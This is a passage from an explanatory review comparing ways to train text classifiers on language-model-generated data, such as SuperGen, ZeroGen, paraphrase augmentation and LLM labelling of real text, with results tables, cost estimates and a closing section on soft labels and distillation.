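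The ranking was meant to find the texts that best fit their class, but *r* only measures how readily the generator writes a text after one prompt. Whether the text belongs to the class also depends on how readily the generator would write it after the other prompt. For two equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives:

$$p(\text{positive}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid w_{\text{pos}})}{p(x\mid w_{\text{pos}})+p(x\mid w_{\text{neg}})}$$

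A bland ten-word sentence about a film's release date might have an average log-probability of −1 per word after either prompt, so its chance of being positive is 50%. A ten-word rave might average −2 after the positive prompt and −3 after the negative one, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely after the positive prompt. The rave's label is almost certainly right, but it ranks below the bland sentence because its average after the positive prompt is lower.

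Some of the text CTRL generates for MNLI is fluent but gets the wrong label. In one example, CTRL was given a sentence listing a play's cast, followed by "In other words", and wrote that many of the actors had not been in the original Broadway cast. SuperGen would label this pair as entailment, but it is neutral because the remark adds new information.

The ranking still helped. When Meng and colleagues chose the same number of texts at random, the average over the seven tasks dropped from 69.4 to 65.1. MNLI accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.7%, but SST-2 accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 91.3%, probably because CTRL seldom generated texts with the wrong sentiment.

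### Training on labels that may be wrong

Meng and colleagues expected some wrong labels to survive the ranking, so they also changed how the classifier learns. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the labelled class to all the classes equally:

$$q_k=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{1}(k=y)+\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and *K* is the number of classes. With ε = 0.15, a positive review has the label (0.925, 0.075) instead of (1, 0). The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the classifier predicts 0.925 for the positive class, so training doesn't push the classifier towards certainty about a label that may be wrong. Smoothed labels look like soft labels, but every text in a class gets the same one. Without smoothing, the average fell four points to 65.2, but CoLA accounts for more than three of those points.

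Temporal ensembling relies on the observation that networks usually learn simple, general patterns before they memorise oddities. If the classifier's predictions keep disagreeing with a label, the label is suspect. Every 100 batches, Meng and colleagues recorded the classifier's prediction *p* for each text and updated a running average:

$$\hat z \leftarrow 0.8\,\hat z + 0.2\,p, \qquad \bar z = \frac{\hat z}{1-0.8^{t}}$$

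Here *t* counts the updates. The average ẑ starts at zero, and the division corrects for this. After one update, z̄ equals the first prediction. After two, it is 44% the first prediction and 56% the second.

A text stayed in training only while z̄ gave its label a probability above 0.8. It could come back later, because each update checked the full set again. The loss also gained a term that holds the classifier close to its own average:

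$$L=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k+\lambda\sum_k \bar z_k\log\frac{\bar z_k}{p_k}$$

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the prediction equals the average and grows as the two move further apart. Its weight λ rises to 10 over the first ten updates, so it reaches that value only near the end of the 1,125 training batches. Without temporal ensembling, accuracy fell by ten points on MNLI but hardly changed on SST-2. The method works best when labelling mistakes are scattered. If CTRL consistently mislabels a whole type of sentence, the classifier can learn the mistake early, and its average will then agree with the wrong label.

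### SuperGen against 32 real examples per class

The classifier was COCO-LM Large, a 367-million-parameter relative of BERT. Meng and colleagues compared it with few-shot methods that had 32 human-labelled examples per class, half for training and half for development. The table shows the few-shot method that had the best average of these. It automatically searches for a prompt and adds real examples to it.

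| Task | SuperGen | Best few-shot method | All human-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment | 92.8 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| MNLI, familiar / new sources | 72.3 / 73.8 | 70.0 / 72.0 | 89.8 / 89.5 |
| QNLI, does the sentence answer the question? | 73.3 | 68.5 | 93.3 |
| RTE, does one text follow from the other? | 65.3 | 71.1 | 80.9 |
| QQP, do two questions mean the same? (F1) | 66.1 | 67.7 | 81.7 |
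| MRPC, do two sentences mean the same? (F1) | 82.2 | 78.1 | 91.4 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation × 100) | 32.7 | 21.8 | 62.6 |
| Average | 69.4 | 67.3 | 84.9 |

SuperGen's lead of two points comes mostly from CoLA. Without that task, SuperGen averages 75.5 and the few-shot method 74.9. The classifiers also differed, since the few-shot figures come from earlier work with RoBERTa-large, another relative of BERT. When Meng and colleagues used RoBERTa-large with SuperGen, MNLI accuracy fell to 69.0% and 70.6%, slightly below the few-shot method. A good description of the classes therefore seems to have helped about as much as 32 labelled examples of each, which is impressive for a method that used none. SuperGen's results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation on MNLI of 0.5 points, against 3.6 for the few-shot method.

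The equivalence held up when Meng and colleagues combined synthetic and real data on MNLI. Synthetic pairs helped a classifier already trained on a few dozen real examples per class, counting those set aside for development. With 128 real examples per class, the synthetic pairs didn't help, and with 256 they made the classifier worse.

CTRL was much worse at classifying texts than at writing them. When prompted to classify real texts, it scored 72.5% on SST-2 and 38.5% on MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because generation uses a language model's word probabilities directly, while classification requires putting the question in an unusual format that ends in a label word.

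### ZeroGen's much smaller classifiers

Ye and colleagues used a plainer method. They removed very short, very long and unfinished texts from GPT-2 XL's output and trained on the remaining 200,000 without any ranking or smoothing. To find out how small the classifier could be, they trained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, as well as DistilBERT. The LSTM had about 7 million parameters, less than half a per cent of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion, and no pre-training, so the synthetic texts were its only training data.

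The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Direct" means that GPT-2 XL classified the real test texts itself.

| Task | Direct | LSTM, synthetic | LSTM, human | DistilBERT, synthetic | DistilBERT, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 80.64 | 79.80 | 84.60 | 84.28 | 87.24 |
| SST-2 | 89.22 | 78.40 | 76.30 | 87.27 | 89.68 |
| QNLI | 60.60 | 52.26 | 69.00 | 71.19 | 88.05 |
| RTE | 57.04 | 58.85 | 54.87 | 59.93 | 58.12 |

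DistilBERT trained on text generated by GPT-2 outperformed GPT-2 itself in 15 of 18 comparisons, which covered three sizes of GPT-2 and six datasets, two of them for question answering. SST-2 with GPT-2 XL is one of the exceptions. The most surprising result comes from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. It classified IMDb reviews at chance level (51.52%), yet DistilBERT reached 73.24% after training on reviews this small model had written. Training GPT-2 XL on its own output also raised its IMDb accuracy from 80.64% to 90.71%. These models evidently had knowledge of sentiment that a classification prompt did not bring out.

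The wins over human labels are less convincing. On SST-2, the LSTM trained on 200,000 synthetic reviews beat one trained on about 6,900 real sentences, a tenth of the 67,000 examples that Devlin and colleagues had used for BERT. An LSTM with no pre-training needs a lot of text to learn what words mean, so the amount of data may explain its lead. DistilBERT, which was already pre-trained on English, did better with the real sentences. On RTE, every score is within ten points of guessing, and DistilBERT's lead over GPT-2 XL amounts to eight pairs in a test set of only 277.

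### What "zero-shot" leaves out

The training sets of SuperGen and ZeroGen contained no human-labelled text, but creating them took a good deal of human knowledge about the tasks. For ZeroGen, Ye and colleagues wrote several prompts for each task and reported the best one. Accuracy ranged from 60.88% to 83.40% across their IMDb prompts and from 67.43% to 86.35% across their SST-2 prompts. Changing "The movie review in positive sentiment is" to "The positive movie review is" lowered accuracy on SST-2 by nine points. As with GPT3Mix, choosing the best prompt required labelled real reviews, which someone with only class names would not have.

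SuperGen was less sensitive to wording, and replacing one label's prompt with a synonymous one never lowered the score by more than 1.7 points. But the prompt "Rating: 5.0" used a code that CTRL had learned in training, not an ordinary description of a class. When Meng and colleagues switched to GPT-2 XL and prompts such as "The film is great", SST-2 accuracy fell from 92.8% to 88.2%. They also found that the "neutral" pairs in MNLI worked better when chosen at random than by rank, which would be hard to discover without labelled examples.

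Naming the subject in the prompt also helps. In *UNIGEN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained DistilBERT on ZeroGen data for several subjects and tested each version across subjects. On Yelp's restaurant reviews, it scored 77.94% after training on synthetic restaurant reviews and 72.77% after training on synthetic film reviews. On tweets, the corresponding gap was six points. A developer who names the wrong kind of text, or does not know what users will send, loses that advantage.

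When Choi and colleagues ran ZeroGen, it also scored far below the original result on IMDb, at 69.13% instead of 84.28%. GPT-2 XL's direct accuracy was lower too, at 70.26% instead of 80.64%. The cause is unclear, but a 15-point gap is a good reason not to rely on any one figure for this method.

A better generator does not automatically solve the problem. When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-2 XL with the 175-billion-parameter OPT and kept the same prompts, DistilBERT's accuracy on IMDb dropped to 79.99%. Choi and colleagues tried three newer generators of about GPT-2 XL's size in their own method, and all three gave lower averages over seven sentiment datasets. Both groups used prompts that had already worked well with GPT-2 XL, so the newer models may have needed different ones.

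### Generators that follow instructions

Current models are trained to follow instructions, so the exact wording of a prompt should matter less. The 2025 experiments by Anikina and colleagues give the most direct test, although even their class descriptions drew on real English examples. In English, XLM-RoBERTa trained on texts generated from these descriptions alone reached an F1 score of 92.4 at classifying the intent of requests, such as setting an alarm, compared with 95.3 when trained on the same number of real texts. Adding real examples to the prompt raised the score to only 93.0 at best.

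Descriptions alone were not enough for the other English tasks, where they gave 72.9 on topic against 90.0 with real texts, and 70.2 on sentiment against 81.0. They also fell short on intent in Welsh, with 63.2 against 91.5. Adding real examples to the prompt and a check by the generator raised the Welsh score to 77.2. Descriptions seem to work best when the classes are concrete and the generator handles the language well.

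In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) found that adding two real examples to a plain prompt made no consistent difference to how confidently a classifier predicted the synthetic texts' labels over the course of training. They generated the texts with open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Llama-3.1 and Olmo-3 families. However, even the plain prompt stated the average length of the human texts, and two datasets that are equally easy to learn may not be equally useful.

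Synthetic reviews were much less useful than human ones for training a classifier on SST-5, which divides film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. RoBERTa-large scored between 38.3% and 43.0% when trained on synthetic reviews and 58.1% when trained on the same number of human ones. The prompts used to generate the synthetic reviews apparently included real examples, so zero-shot prompting alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A prompt that asks for a "somewhat positive" review does not specify how the annotators separated that grade from the neighbouring ones.

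Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, report a more favourable comparison for synthetic training sets in general. They trained classifiers entirely on texts from GPT-4 and two smaller models, in eight languages. These classifiers beat GPT-4's zero-shot classification at sorting voice commands into 18 areas, but lost to it on the sentiment of tweets. At sorting Bible sentences into six topics, they roughly matched classifiers trained on real data, which consisted of only 860 sentences per language. For simple tasks, logistic regression, a very simple classifier, worked best on top of a frozen pre-trained network. Fine-tuned BERT consistently did worse on the synthetic data, perhaps because adjusting the whole network makes it easier to learn patterns peculiar to the generated text.

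Getting varied examples from zero-shot prompting remains difficult, even with stronger models. Few-shot generation can draw different seeds each time, but a prompt made only of class names is the same on every request, so any variety has to come from chance. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro only a description of a medical question-and-answer dataset. When they requested one example at a time, the measured diversity fell almost to zero. Requesting as many examples as would fit in one answer worked much better, presumably because the earlier examples were in the model's context. Singh and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival generator, and their data was for training language models, not classifiers, but the difficulty would be the same for film reviews.

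Ye and colleagues found a simple remedy in 2022. They first had GPT-2 XL generate a film title and then put the title in the prompt, which raised DistilBERT's accuracy on IMDb from 81.84% to 83.40%. SuperGen uses Wikipedia sentences for the same purpose when generating sentence pairs. Neither remedy needs human labels, though SuperGen's needs real text.

The value of that freedom depends on how hard it is to find a handful of examples. Singh and colleagues describe having no data at all as the most common situation in practice. Pecher and colleagues used seed examples because earlier comparisons had found that this worked significantly better, and they consider ten per class feasible even for languages with few resources. Someone who can write ten typical requests in an afternoon has little reason to do without them. The case for class names alone is strongest when nobody yet knows what a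 typical text looks like, as with a chatbot feature that has no users, but then there are also no real texts to test the classifier on.

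## The case for cheaper methods and real text

A developer who starts with ten labelled texts can often collect thirty or more per class within a week. Sceptics argue that a large language model adds little after that. Simpler programs can reword the labelled texts for a few cents. If there are plenty of unlabelled texts, it makes more sense to have the language model label those than invent new ones.

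### Ways to reword a labelled text

*AugGPT* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to reword each seed example in six ways. One sentence from a medical abstract, "The follow-up rate after 5 years was 85%", became "The data indicated a follow-up rate of 85% 5 years post-study". Another version called the rate "impressive", which the original did not. The label was still correct because it described the sentence's role in the abstract, such as method or result. In a sentiment task, adding "impressive" could make a neutral sentence positive.

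Back-translation also produces paraphrases, but it uses translation models much smaller than ChatGPT. It gives little control over the result, and if the translations in both directions are good, they may return the original sentence.

A third method uses BERT's ability to predict hidden words, which it learned in its original training. To insert a word, a program puts a blank at a random place in the sentence and BERT fills it, so "a feast for the eyes" might become "a real feast for the eyes". To replace a word, the program hides one that is already there. Replacement is risky for sentiment data because the new word may not fit the label. If the program hides "dull" in "the plot is dull", BERT may well suggest "simple" or "brilliant". Some versions reduce the risk by first fine-tuning BERT on the labelled texts with the label in front of each sentence, so that its suggestions depend on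 the class.

### Paraphrasing against word insertion

In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) compared three cheaper methods (back-translation, BERT insertion and BERT replacement) with two large language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 8B. They used six English datasets, two each for news topics, review sentiment and the intent of enquiries. They drew 5 to 100 seed examples per class and produced up to 15 new versions of each. The large language models paraphrased the seeds, inserted words or swapped words for synonyms.

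Cegin and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while QLoRA keeps the original weights fixed in compressed form and trains a small number of added ones. They ran each combination ten times on each of three random selections of seeds, for a total of 267,300 training runs.

Paraphrasing was the best use of the large models in 56% of cases, and BERT insertion was the best of the cheaper methods, also in 56%. Cegin and colleagues then compared the two directly, using ten runs of each method in every comparison.

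| Classifier and training | Paraphrasing significantly better | No significant difference | BERT insertion significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full | 101 | 119 | 8 |
| DistilBERT, full | 90 | 128 | 10 |
| RoBERTa, full | 51 | 152 | 25 |
| BERT, QLoRA | 70 | 95 | 63 |
| DistilBERT, QLoRA | 100 | 73 | 55 |
| RoBERTa, QLoRA | 49 | 107 | 72 |
| Total | 461 | 674 | 233 |

The middle column gives half the published number of ties, because the original table appears to count every tie twice. A dataset with seven seed sizes, three selections of seeds and two generators allows 42 comparisons, and the published counts add up to 42 only when the ties are halved. The same correction works for every dataset and classifier. It lowers the share of comparisons with no significant difference from two-thirds to about half.

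Cegin and colleagues conclude that BERT insertion was as good as paraphrasing or better in most cases. This holds in 66% of comparisons, but paraphrasing was as good as insertion or better in 83%. With full fine-tuning, paraphrasing did better in 242 comparisons and worse in 43. With only ten runs per method, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two methods are equal.

The size of the gains better supports the sceptics' case. With 5 to 20 seeds per class, where paraphrasing beat insertion, its accuracy was 2–11% higher under full fine-tuning and 3–17% higher under QLoRA. From 30 seeds upwards, the gains shrank to 0.5–4% under full fine-tuning and 1.5–6% under QLoRA, and insertion won more often. Pecher and colleagues found a similar limit, with synthetic texts performing as well as human-labelled ones only up to about 100 texts.

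The results also depend on the classifier. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the three in about 80% of cases, and it gained least from paraphrasing. Under QLoRA, it did better with BERT insertion than with paraphrasing. But the QLoRA results are erratic. On Yelp reviews, insertion did better in 38 of 42 comparisons with BERT as the classifier, while paraphrasing did better in 31 of 42 with DistilBERT. Both classifiers were trained on the same texts, so these results probably depend more on the training method than on the quality of the texts.

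Large models were no better than BERT at small edits. When they only swapped words for synonyms, their texts were generally less useful than those made by inserting words with BERT. On one of the intent datasets, synonym swapping won no comparisons under full fine-tuning. The advantage of large models seems to come from being free to rewrite the whole sentence.

### Labels, duplicates and cost

Cegin and colleagues checked a random tenth of the new texts by hand. All the checked paraphrases from the large models kept the meaning and label of their seed texts, as did 98–99% of the back-translated texts and 95–97% of those made by inserting or replacing words. Most of the errors in this last group involved names. The cheaper methods therefore made few labelling mistakes, although the researchers did this check themselves.

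Back-translation had a different problem. About 80% of its output was duplicates, so 15 attempts produced only two or three different texts, whereas the large models produced no duplicates. The translations went only through German, and using more languages would probably have helped.

Generating 15 versions of each of 100 seed examples per class cost about $5 with a large model, $3 with back-translation and $0.30 with BERT insertion. The large model took 70 minutes, with estimated carbon emissions of 0.13 kg. BERT took 40 minutes, with estimated emissions of 0.047 kg.

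The sixteenfold difference in price amounts to only $4.70. Ding and colleagues estimate that human labels cost 7 to 10 cents each, so the saving would pay for roughly 50 to 60 of them. With 20 seeds per class, where paraphrasing helps most, the large model would cost about $1. RoBERTa and DistilBERT needed fewer than five new texts per seed under full fine-tuning, which would cut the cost further.

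Prices have fallen as well. When Ding and colleagues labelled their 3,000 film-review sentences with ChatGPT instead of GPT-3, the cost fell from $11.31 to $1.50, and BERT's accuracy dropped by less than half a point. At the January 2026 rates in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, GPT-4o would classify 3,000 full-length IMDb reviews, each roughly ten times as long as one of those sentences, for about $2.50. Cost is therefore a weak objection for a dataset of a few thousand texts. A better objection is that with 30 or more seeds per class, the extra texts may not noticeably improve the classifier.

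### Why earlier studies disagreed

*AugGPT* reported a clear win for ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues first trained BERT on a larger set with other classes, then gave it two real examples per class and six ChatGPT paraphrases of each. On spoken descriptions of medical symptoms, the paraphrases raised accuracy from 63.6% to 88.9%, compared with 77.8% for back-translation. This dataset has only 231 sentences, and all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/99, which suggests a test set of 99 sentences. If so, ChatGPT's lead over back-translation is 11 sentences.

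Results on the two larger datasets gave the sceptics more support. On Amazon reviews, which BERT had to sort by type of product, the paraphrases tied at 81.6% with inserting random words from a news vocabulary. On medical abstracts, BERT scored 79.2% without any added texts, 82.6% with random characters inserted, and 83.5% with the paraphrases. Each insertion method was the best of 19 cheaper methods on its dataset, so its score may be partly due to luck. Still, inserting random characters raised the score on medical abstracts, even though they can't teach a classifier much about medicine.

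In *ZeroShotDataAug*, Ubani, Polat and Nielsen (2023) had ChatGPT write new texts as well as paraphrases. They started with ten real examples per class and used prompts such as "Generate 20 sentences that are positive reviews to a movie". They called this zero-shot, although they wrote the prompts after looking at five real examples of each class. The new texts raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 52.9% to 78.1%, while the best of the cheaper methods reached 58.0%.

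However, Ubani and colleagues took all the figures that did not involve ChatGPT from an earlier paper. An accuracy of 52.9% on a two-class task is barely better than guessing, which suggests that BERT had hardly learned anything. They say their training settings were similar to those in the earlier paper. With those settings, 20 film reviews fit into a single batch, so twelve passes through them adjust the weights only twelve times. Adding texts of any kind would increase the number of adjustments.

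Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) tested this explanation in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*. They trained BERT on the same amounts of real data but stopped only after 50 passes without improvement on a validation set. They also tuned the learning rate and label smoothing. The last column shows their results, next to those from Ubani and colleagues. SNIPS contains commands to a digital assistant, and TREC contains questions sorted by type of answer.

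| Dataset | Real texts only | Best cheap method | ChatGPT paraphrases | New ChatGPT texts | Real texts only, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 69.6 | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| SNIPS | 79.4 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| TREC | 48.6 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

The names SNIPS and TREC seem to be swapped in Piedboeuf and Langlais's published table, as the starting figures for each match those for the other in *ZeroShotDataAug*. With the names corrected, better training alone matched or beat the best cheap method on SST-2 and SNIPS and came within half a point of it on TREC. It also did as well as ChatGPT's paraphrases on SNIPS and TREC, but new texts from ChatGPT still did clearly better on SST-2 and TREC.

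This comparison is not quite fair, because classifiers trained on the extra texts might also have improved with better training. Piedboeuf and Langlais therefore trained BERT carefully with every method, starting from only 10 or 20 real texts in total. They also included a control that added only exact copies of the real texts. The table gives averages over five datasets, using accuracy for two-class tasks and F1 for the others.

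| Texts added | 10 real texts | 20 real texts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| word edits | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| back-translations | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| ChatGPT paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| new ChatGPT texts, no examples in the prompt | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| new ChatGPT texts, three examples in the prompt | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| more real texts | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Rewording texts, whether with a simple program or with ChatGPT, was no better than copying them. Only generating new texts helped, and it helped less than adding the same number of real ones. Piedboeuf and Langlais conclude that the gains from rewording in earlier studies came from extra training, not from new information about the task. They had reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's paraphrases had no clear advantage over cheaper methods.

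The averages hide large differences between tasks. Adding ChatGPT's new reviews to ten real film reviews raised accuracy from 62.4% to 87.7%, while adding more real reviews raised it to 82.3%. On ironic tweets, the same method lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 49.2%. ChatGPT's sentences didn't sound much like tweets, and BERT could barely do this task even without them.

Cegin and colleagues compared paraphrasing with word insertion. Both methods add texts, so extra training explains less of their result. They found an advantage for paraphrasing with few seeds, whereas Piedboeuf and Langlais found none. Differences between the studies may explain the disagreement. The smallest training sets had five texts per class in Cegin and colleagues' study and two per class on TREC in Piedboeuf and Langlais's. Cegin and colleagues also trained for a fixed 30 passes under full fine-tuning, and two of the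 five datasets that Piedboeuf and Langlais used were about irony. The advantage of paraphrasing is probably real but small, and it may depend on how long the classifier trains.

More recent work has not settled whether new texts are better than reworded ones. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) tests four approaches on GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled with emotions, and finds that paraphrasing and back-translation work at least as well as writing new texts. But the study used ChatGPT for these traditional methods too, so the result is stronger evidence for staying close to real texts than for using cheap tools. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026), a review, still finds that cheap tools bring only modest gains for BERT-like classifiers, and that these gains shrink as the dataset grows.

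### Labels that researchers leave out

Studies of small training sets often use a much larger validation set, as the GPT3Mix experiments did. A developer with that many labelled texts could simply train on them.

Piedboeuf and Langlais measured how much it helps to train on the validation texts as well. With only the small training sets and no validation data, BERT averaged 47.9, which rose to 57.2 when they added new ChatGPT texts based on three examples. When they instead moved the validation texts, between 460 and 872 per dataset, into the training set, BERT averaged 75.8 without any extra texts. Copying the real texts raised that average to 78.6, while adding the ChatGPT texts instead lowered it to 71.6.

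So a few hundred real labels were far more useful than anything ChatGPT wrote. At Ding and colleagues' prices, 500 labels would cost about $35 to $50. That is a small sum for most projects, provided the texts exist and ordinary annotators can label them.

### Having the model label real text

The sceptics' other alternative is to have the large model label real texts. Its labels may be wrong, but the texts are the kind the classifier will be used on. When a model writes the texts, the labels may be wrong and the texts may also differ from real ones. The 14-point lead for labelling in Ding and colleagues' film-review test fits this argument.

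Kaddour and Liu (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, made the same comparison with GPT-NeoX, an open model of 20 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the few real examples, then used it either to label existing texts or to write new ones with labels. They trained RoBERTa-large on the result together with the real examples.

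The clearest test was RTE, where the classifier decides whether one text follows from another. RoBERTa scored 60.65% with 125 human-labelled pairs. Adding 2,000 pairs that GPT-NeoX had generated raised the score to 66.79%, while adding 2,000 pairs that it had labelled but not written raised it to 83.20%. RoBERTa scored 86.60% with all 2,500 human-labelled pairs, so the pairs GPT-NeoX only labelled closed most of the gap, compared with less than a quarter for the pairs it generated.

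Labelling also did better than generation on SLURP, a set of requests to a home assistant, scoring 86.13% against 82.59% with equal amounts of added data. Kaddour and Liu used more labelled than generated texts in most of their other comparisons, which makes those comparisons less informative. Generation did better only on MultiRC, which tests reading comprehension, when 5% of the real training data was available. Generated examples gave 72.85% there and labelled ones 71.51%, even though there were about six times as many labelled ones.

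Labelling had failed on FewRel, where Ding and colleagues had to explain 64 relations in a single prompt. In *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration*, Walshe, Moon and colleagues (2025) avoided this with a program that ranks the classes by how well they match a text, then shows the model one class description at a time until the model accepts one. This gave better labels than the plain method. The program can also stop after the most promising classes and leave difficult texts unlabelled. Walshe and colleagues didn't compare it with generation, so it is unclear whether labelling would now beat generation on FewRel. But the earlier failure was at least partly due to how the prompt presented the classes.

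Labelling has become cheaper in other ways too. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) had a large model write short programs that assign labels, instead of asking it about every text. The developer can run these programs on any number of texts at almost no cost and read them to see why a text got its label. Total labelling costs fell about 500-fold, and performance improved by 12.9% on average. Developers can also spend more and use several models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which three models produced 48,330 labels for media bias by majority vote. Classifiers trained on these labels matched those trained on human labels, and on several measures they beat the individual models used for the labelling.

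Labels that a language model assigns to real text can still harm the classifier trained on them. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports experiments on four datasets in which BERT trained on such labels lost some accuracy, varied more between runs and stopped improving early. Neither of the two remedies tested made training more stable. A developer who checks only the average accuracy could miss the variation between runs and deploy a classifier from a bad one.

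Generated text is still far from being a full substitute for real text. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), models trained only on synthetic course reviews recovered about 52% of the performance of a model trained on real ones. Training on synthetic reviews first and real ones afterwards matched or slightly outperformed training on real reviews alone.

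### When there is nothing to label

All of this assumes that the developer has real text, which doesn't yet exist for a new chatbot and which a hospital may not be allowed to share. Kaddour and Liu point out that unlabelled text can be harder to get than generated text. On two text-writing tasks, they found that training on half labelled and half generated data worked almost as well as training on the same total amount of labelled data. If that holds for classification, a developer with only a few unlabelled texts could label those and generate the rest.

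Rare classes are another problem for labelling. Suppose one message in a thousand is fraudulent. To find 100 fraudulent messages, a model would have to label about 100,000, which would cost around $50 at the ChatGPT price above. That is affordable, but if the model wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary messages, it adds 999 false cases to the 100 real ones, so more than nine in ten of the "fraud" labels are wrong. A generator can write 100 fraudulent messages on request, although they may not look much like real fraud.

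The sceptics' experiments hardly test this case. Piedboeuf and Langlais limit their conclusions to balanced tasks, in which the classes are about equally common. Cegin and colleagues chose classes of similar size and reduced some of the larger ones. They used four classes of airline enquiries from ATIS but left out the dominant one, ordinary questions about flights. That removed the imbalance that LAMBADA's creators had used to explain their large gain.

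Ding and colleagues' labelling experiment may also overstate how well labelling works in practice. Their unlabelled texts came from human-labelled datasets with the labels removed, so every text belonged to one of the classes and resembled the test set. A company's message archive contains greetings, spam and requests that fit no class.

Generation can beat human labelling when there are many classes and the budget is small. On FewRel, BERT reached an F1 score of 67.71 when trained on generated sentences that cost $99, but only 34.22 when trained on 704 human-labelled sentences, which Ding and colleagues estimated would cost between $101 and $200. Those 704 sentences amount to about 11 per relation, which is within the range of 5 to 20 per class where paraphrasing also helped most.

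Every method works less well in a language with little written text. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), on the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe, notes that back-translation can introduce errors when the translation system is poor, and that large models also write worse in such languages. Anikina and colleagues came within 5% of real data in some cases, using real examples in the language and a revision step. On six Indian languages, including Sindhi and Sanskrit, simple augmentation worked better than large models, according to *IndiText Boost to Low Resource Languages*, Slator's summary of a January 2024 study. The models have improved since then, but a shortage of real text is not by itself a reason to expect good generated text.

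## What soft labels add

Soft labels, which keep the generator's probability for every class, help only if those probabilities reflect the text and not the generator's quirks. An early test showed a large benefit, but later tests have shown little or none.

### Reading a probability for each class

For GPT3Mix, Yoo and colleagues calculate the soft label of each synthetic text *x* from GPT-3's probabilities for the class words *v*(*y*), such as "positive":

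$$q_y=\frac{p_{\text{LM}}\big(v(y)\mid x\big)}{\sum_{y'}p_{\text{LM}}\big(v(y')\mid x\big)}$$

For the synthetic review "Groundbreaking, disturbing", this gave 75% positive and 25% negative. The division discards how much probability went to words that name no class. Raw probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 produce the same label as 0.06 and 0.02, although in the second case GPT-3 would have written some other word 92% of the time.

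When class names have several words, the probability of the first word may not separate them, since "very positive" and "very negative" both start with "very". *Heirloom* (2026), a method for carrying a user's film tags from one phone model to the next, uses the first position at which two labels differ. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) tested ways of scoring the whole label. The simplest is to multiply the probabilities of its words. If "very" has a probability of 0.4, and "positive" has 0.9 after "very", the label scores 0.36. Each extra word multiplies the score by another number below one, so long labels tend to score lower. Counting only the words at which labels diverge reduces this problem. It worked about as well as scoring full labels and needed 88–96% fewer steps on the three largest label sets.

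### What changes in training

The effect on the classifier follows from the cross-entropy loss. If *z*ₖ is the classifier's score for class *k*, the softmax function makes log *p*ₖ equal to *z*ₖ minus the logarithm of Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The label's probabilities sum to one, so the loss for one text is:

$$L=-\sum_k q_k z_k+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-q_k$$

The gradient on each score is the prediction minus the target, and training moves the score in the opposite direction. Suppose the classifier rates "Groundbreaking, disturbing" 90% positive. With the soft label, the gradient on the positive score is 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15, so training lowers the score. With a hard positive label, it is 0.90 − 1 = −0.10, so training raises the score, and would still raise it at 99%. Early in training, when the classifier is at 50%, both labels raise the score, but the hard label's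 gradient is twice as large.

Hard labels drawn at random from the generator's probabilities can preserve the same information on average as soft labels. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, use this equivalence for models that generate text. In the example, three draws in four would label the review positive, with a gradient of −0.10, and one in four would label it negative, with a gradient of +0.90. The average is +0.15, the same as for the soft label, so over many similar reviews random hard labels would have the same average effect on training, with more noise. Always choosing the most likely class would lose this information, because every one of these reviews would count as fully positive.

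The same researchers found that a mixture of hard and soft labels worked better than soft labels alone. They attribute the gain to the way an early mistake in a generated text affects the words after it. That explanation doesn't apply to a classifier, which gives only one answer.

### Learning from a teacher's doubts

Researchers used knowledge distillation for image classifiers long before GPT-3. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a cat picture to which the large model, or teacher, assigns probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The small model, or student, can learn from these numbers that a cat looks more like a fox than like a rabbit. Researchers usually call this extra information "dark knowledge". Soft labels contain much less of it in a task with two classes, where they can only show how uncertain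 the text's class is.

Where human labels are also available, a common loss combines the two:

$$L=\alpha\,\text{CE}(y,p)+(1-\alpha)\,T^2\,\text{KL}\big(q^{(T)}\,\|\,p^{(T)}\big)$$

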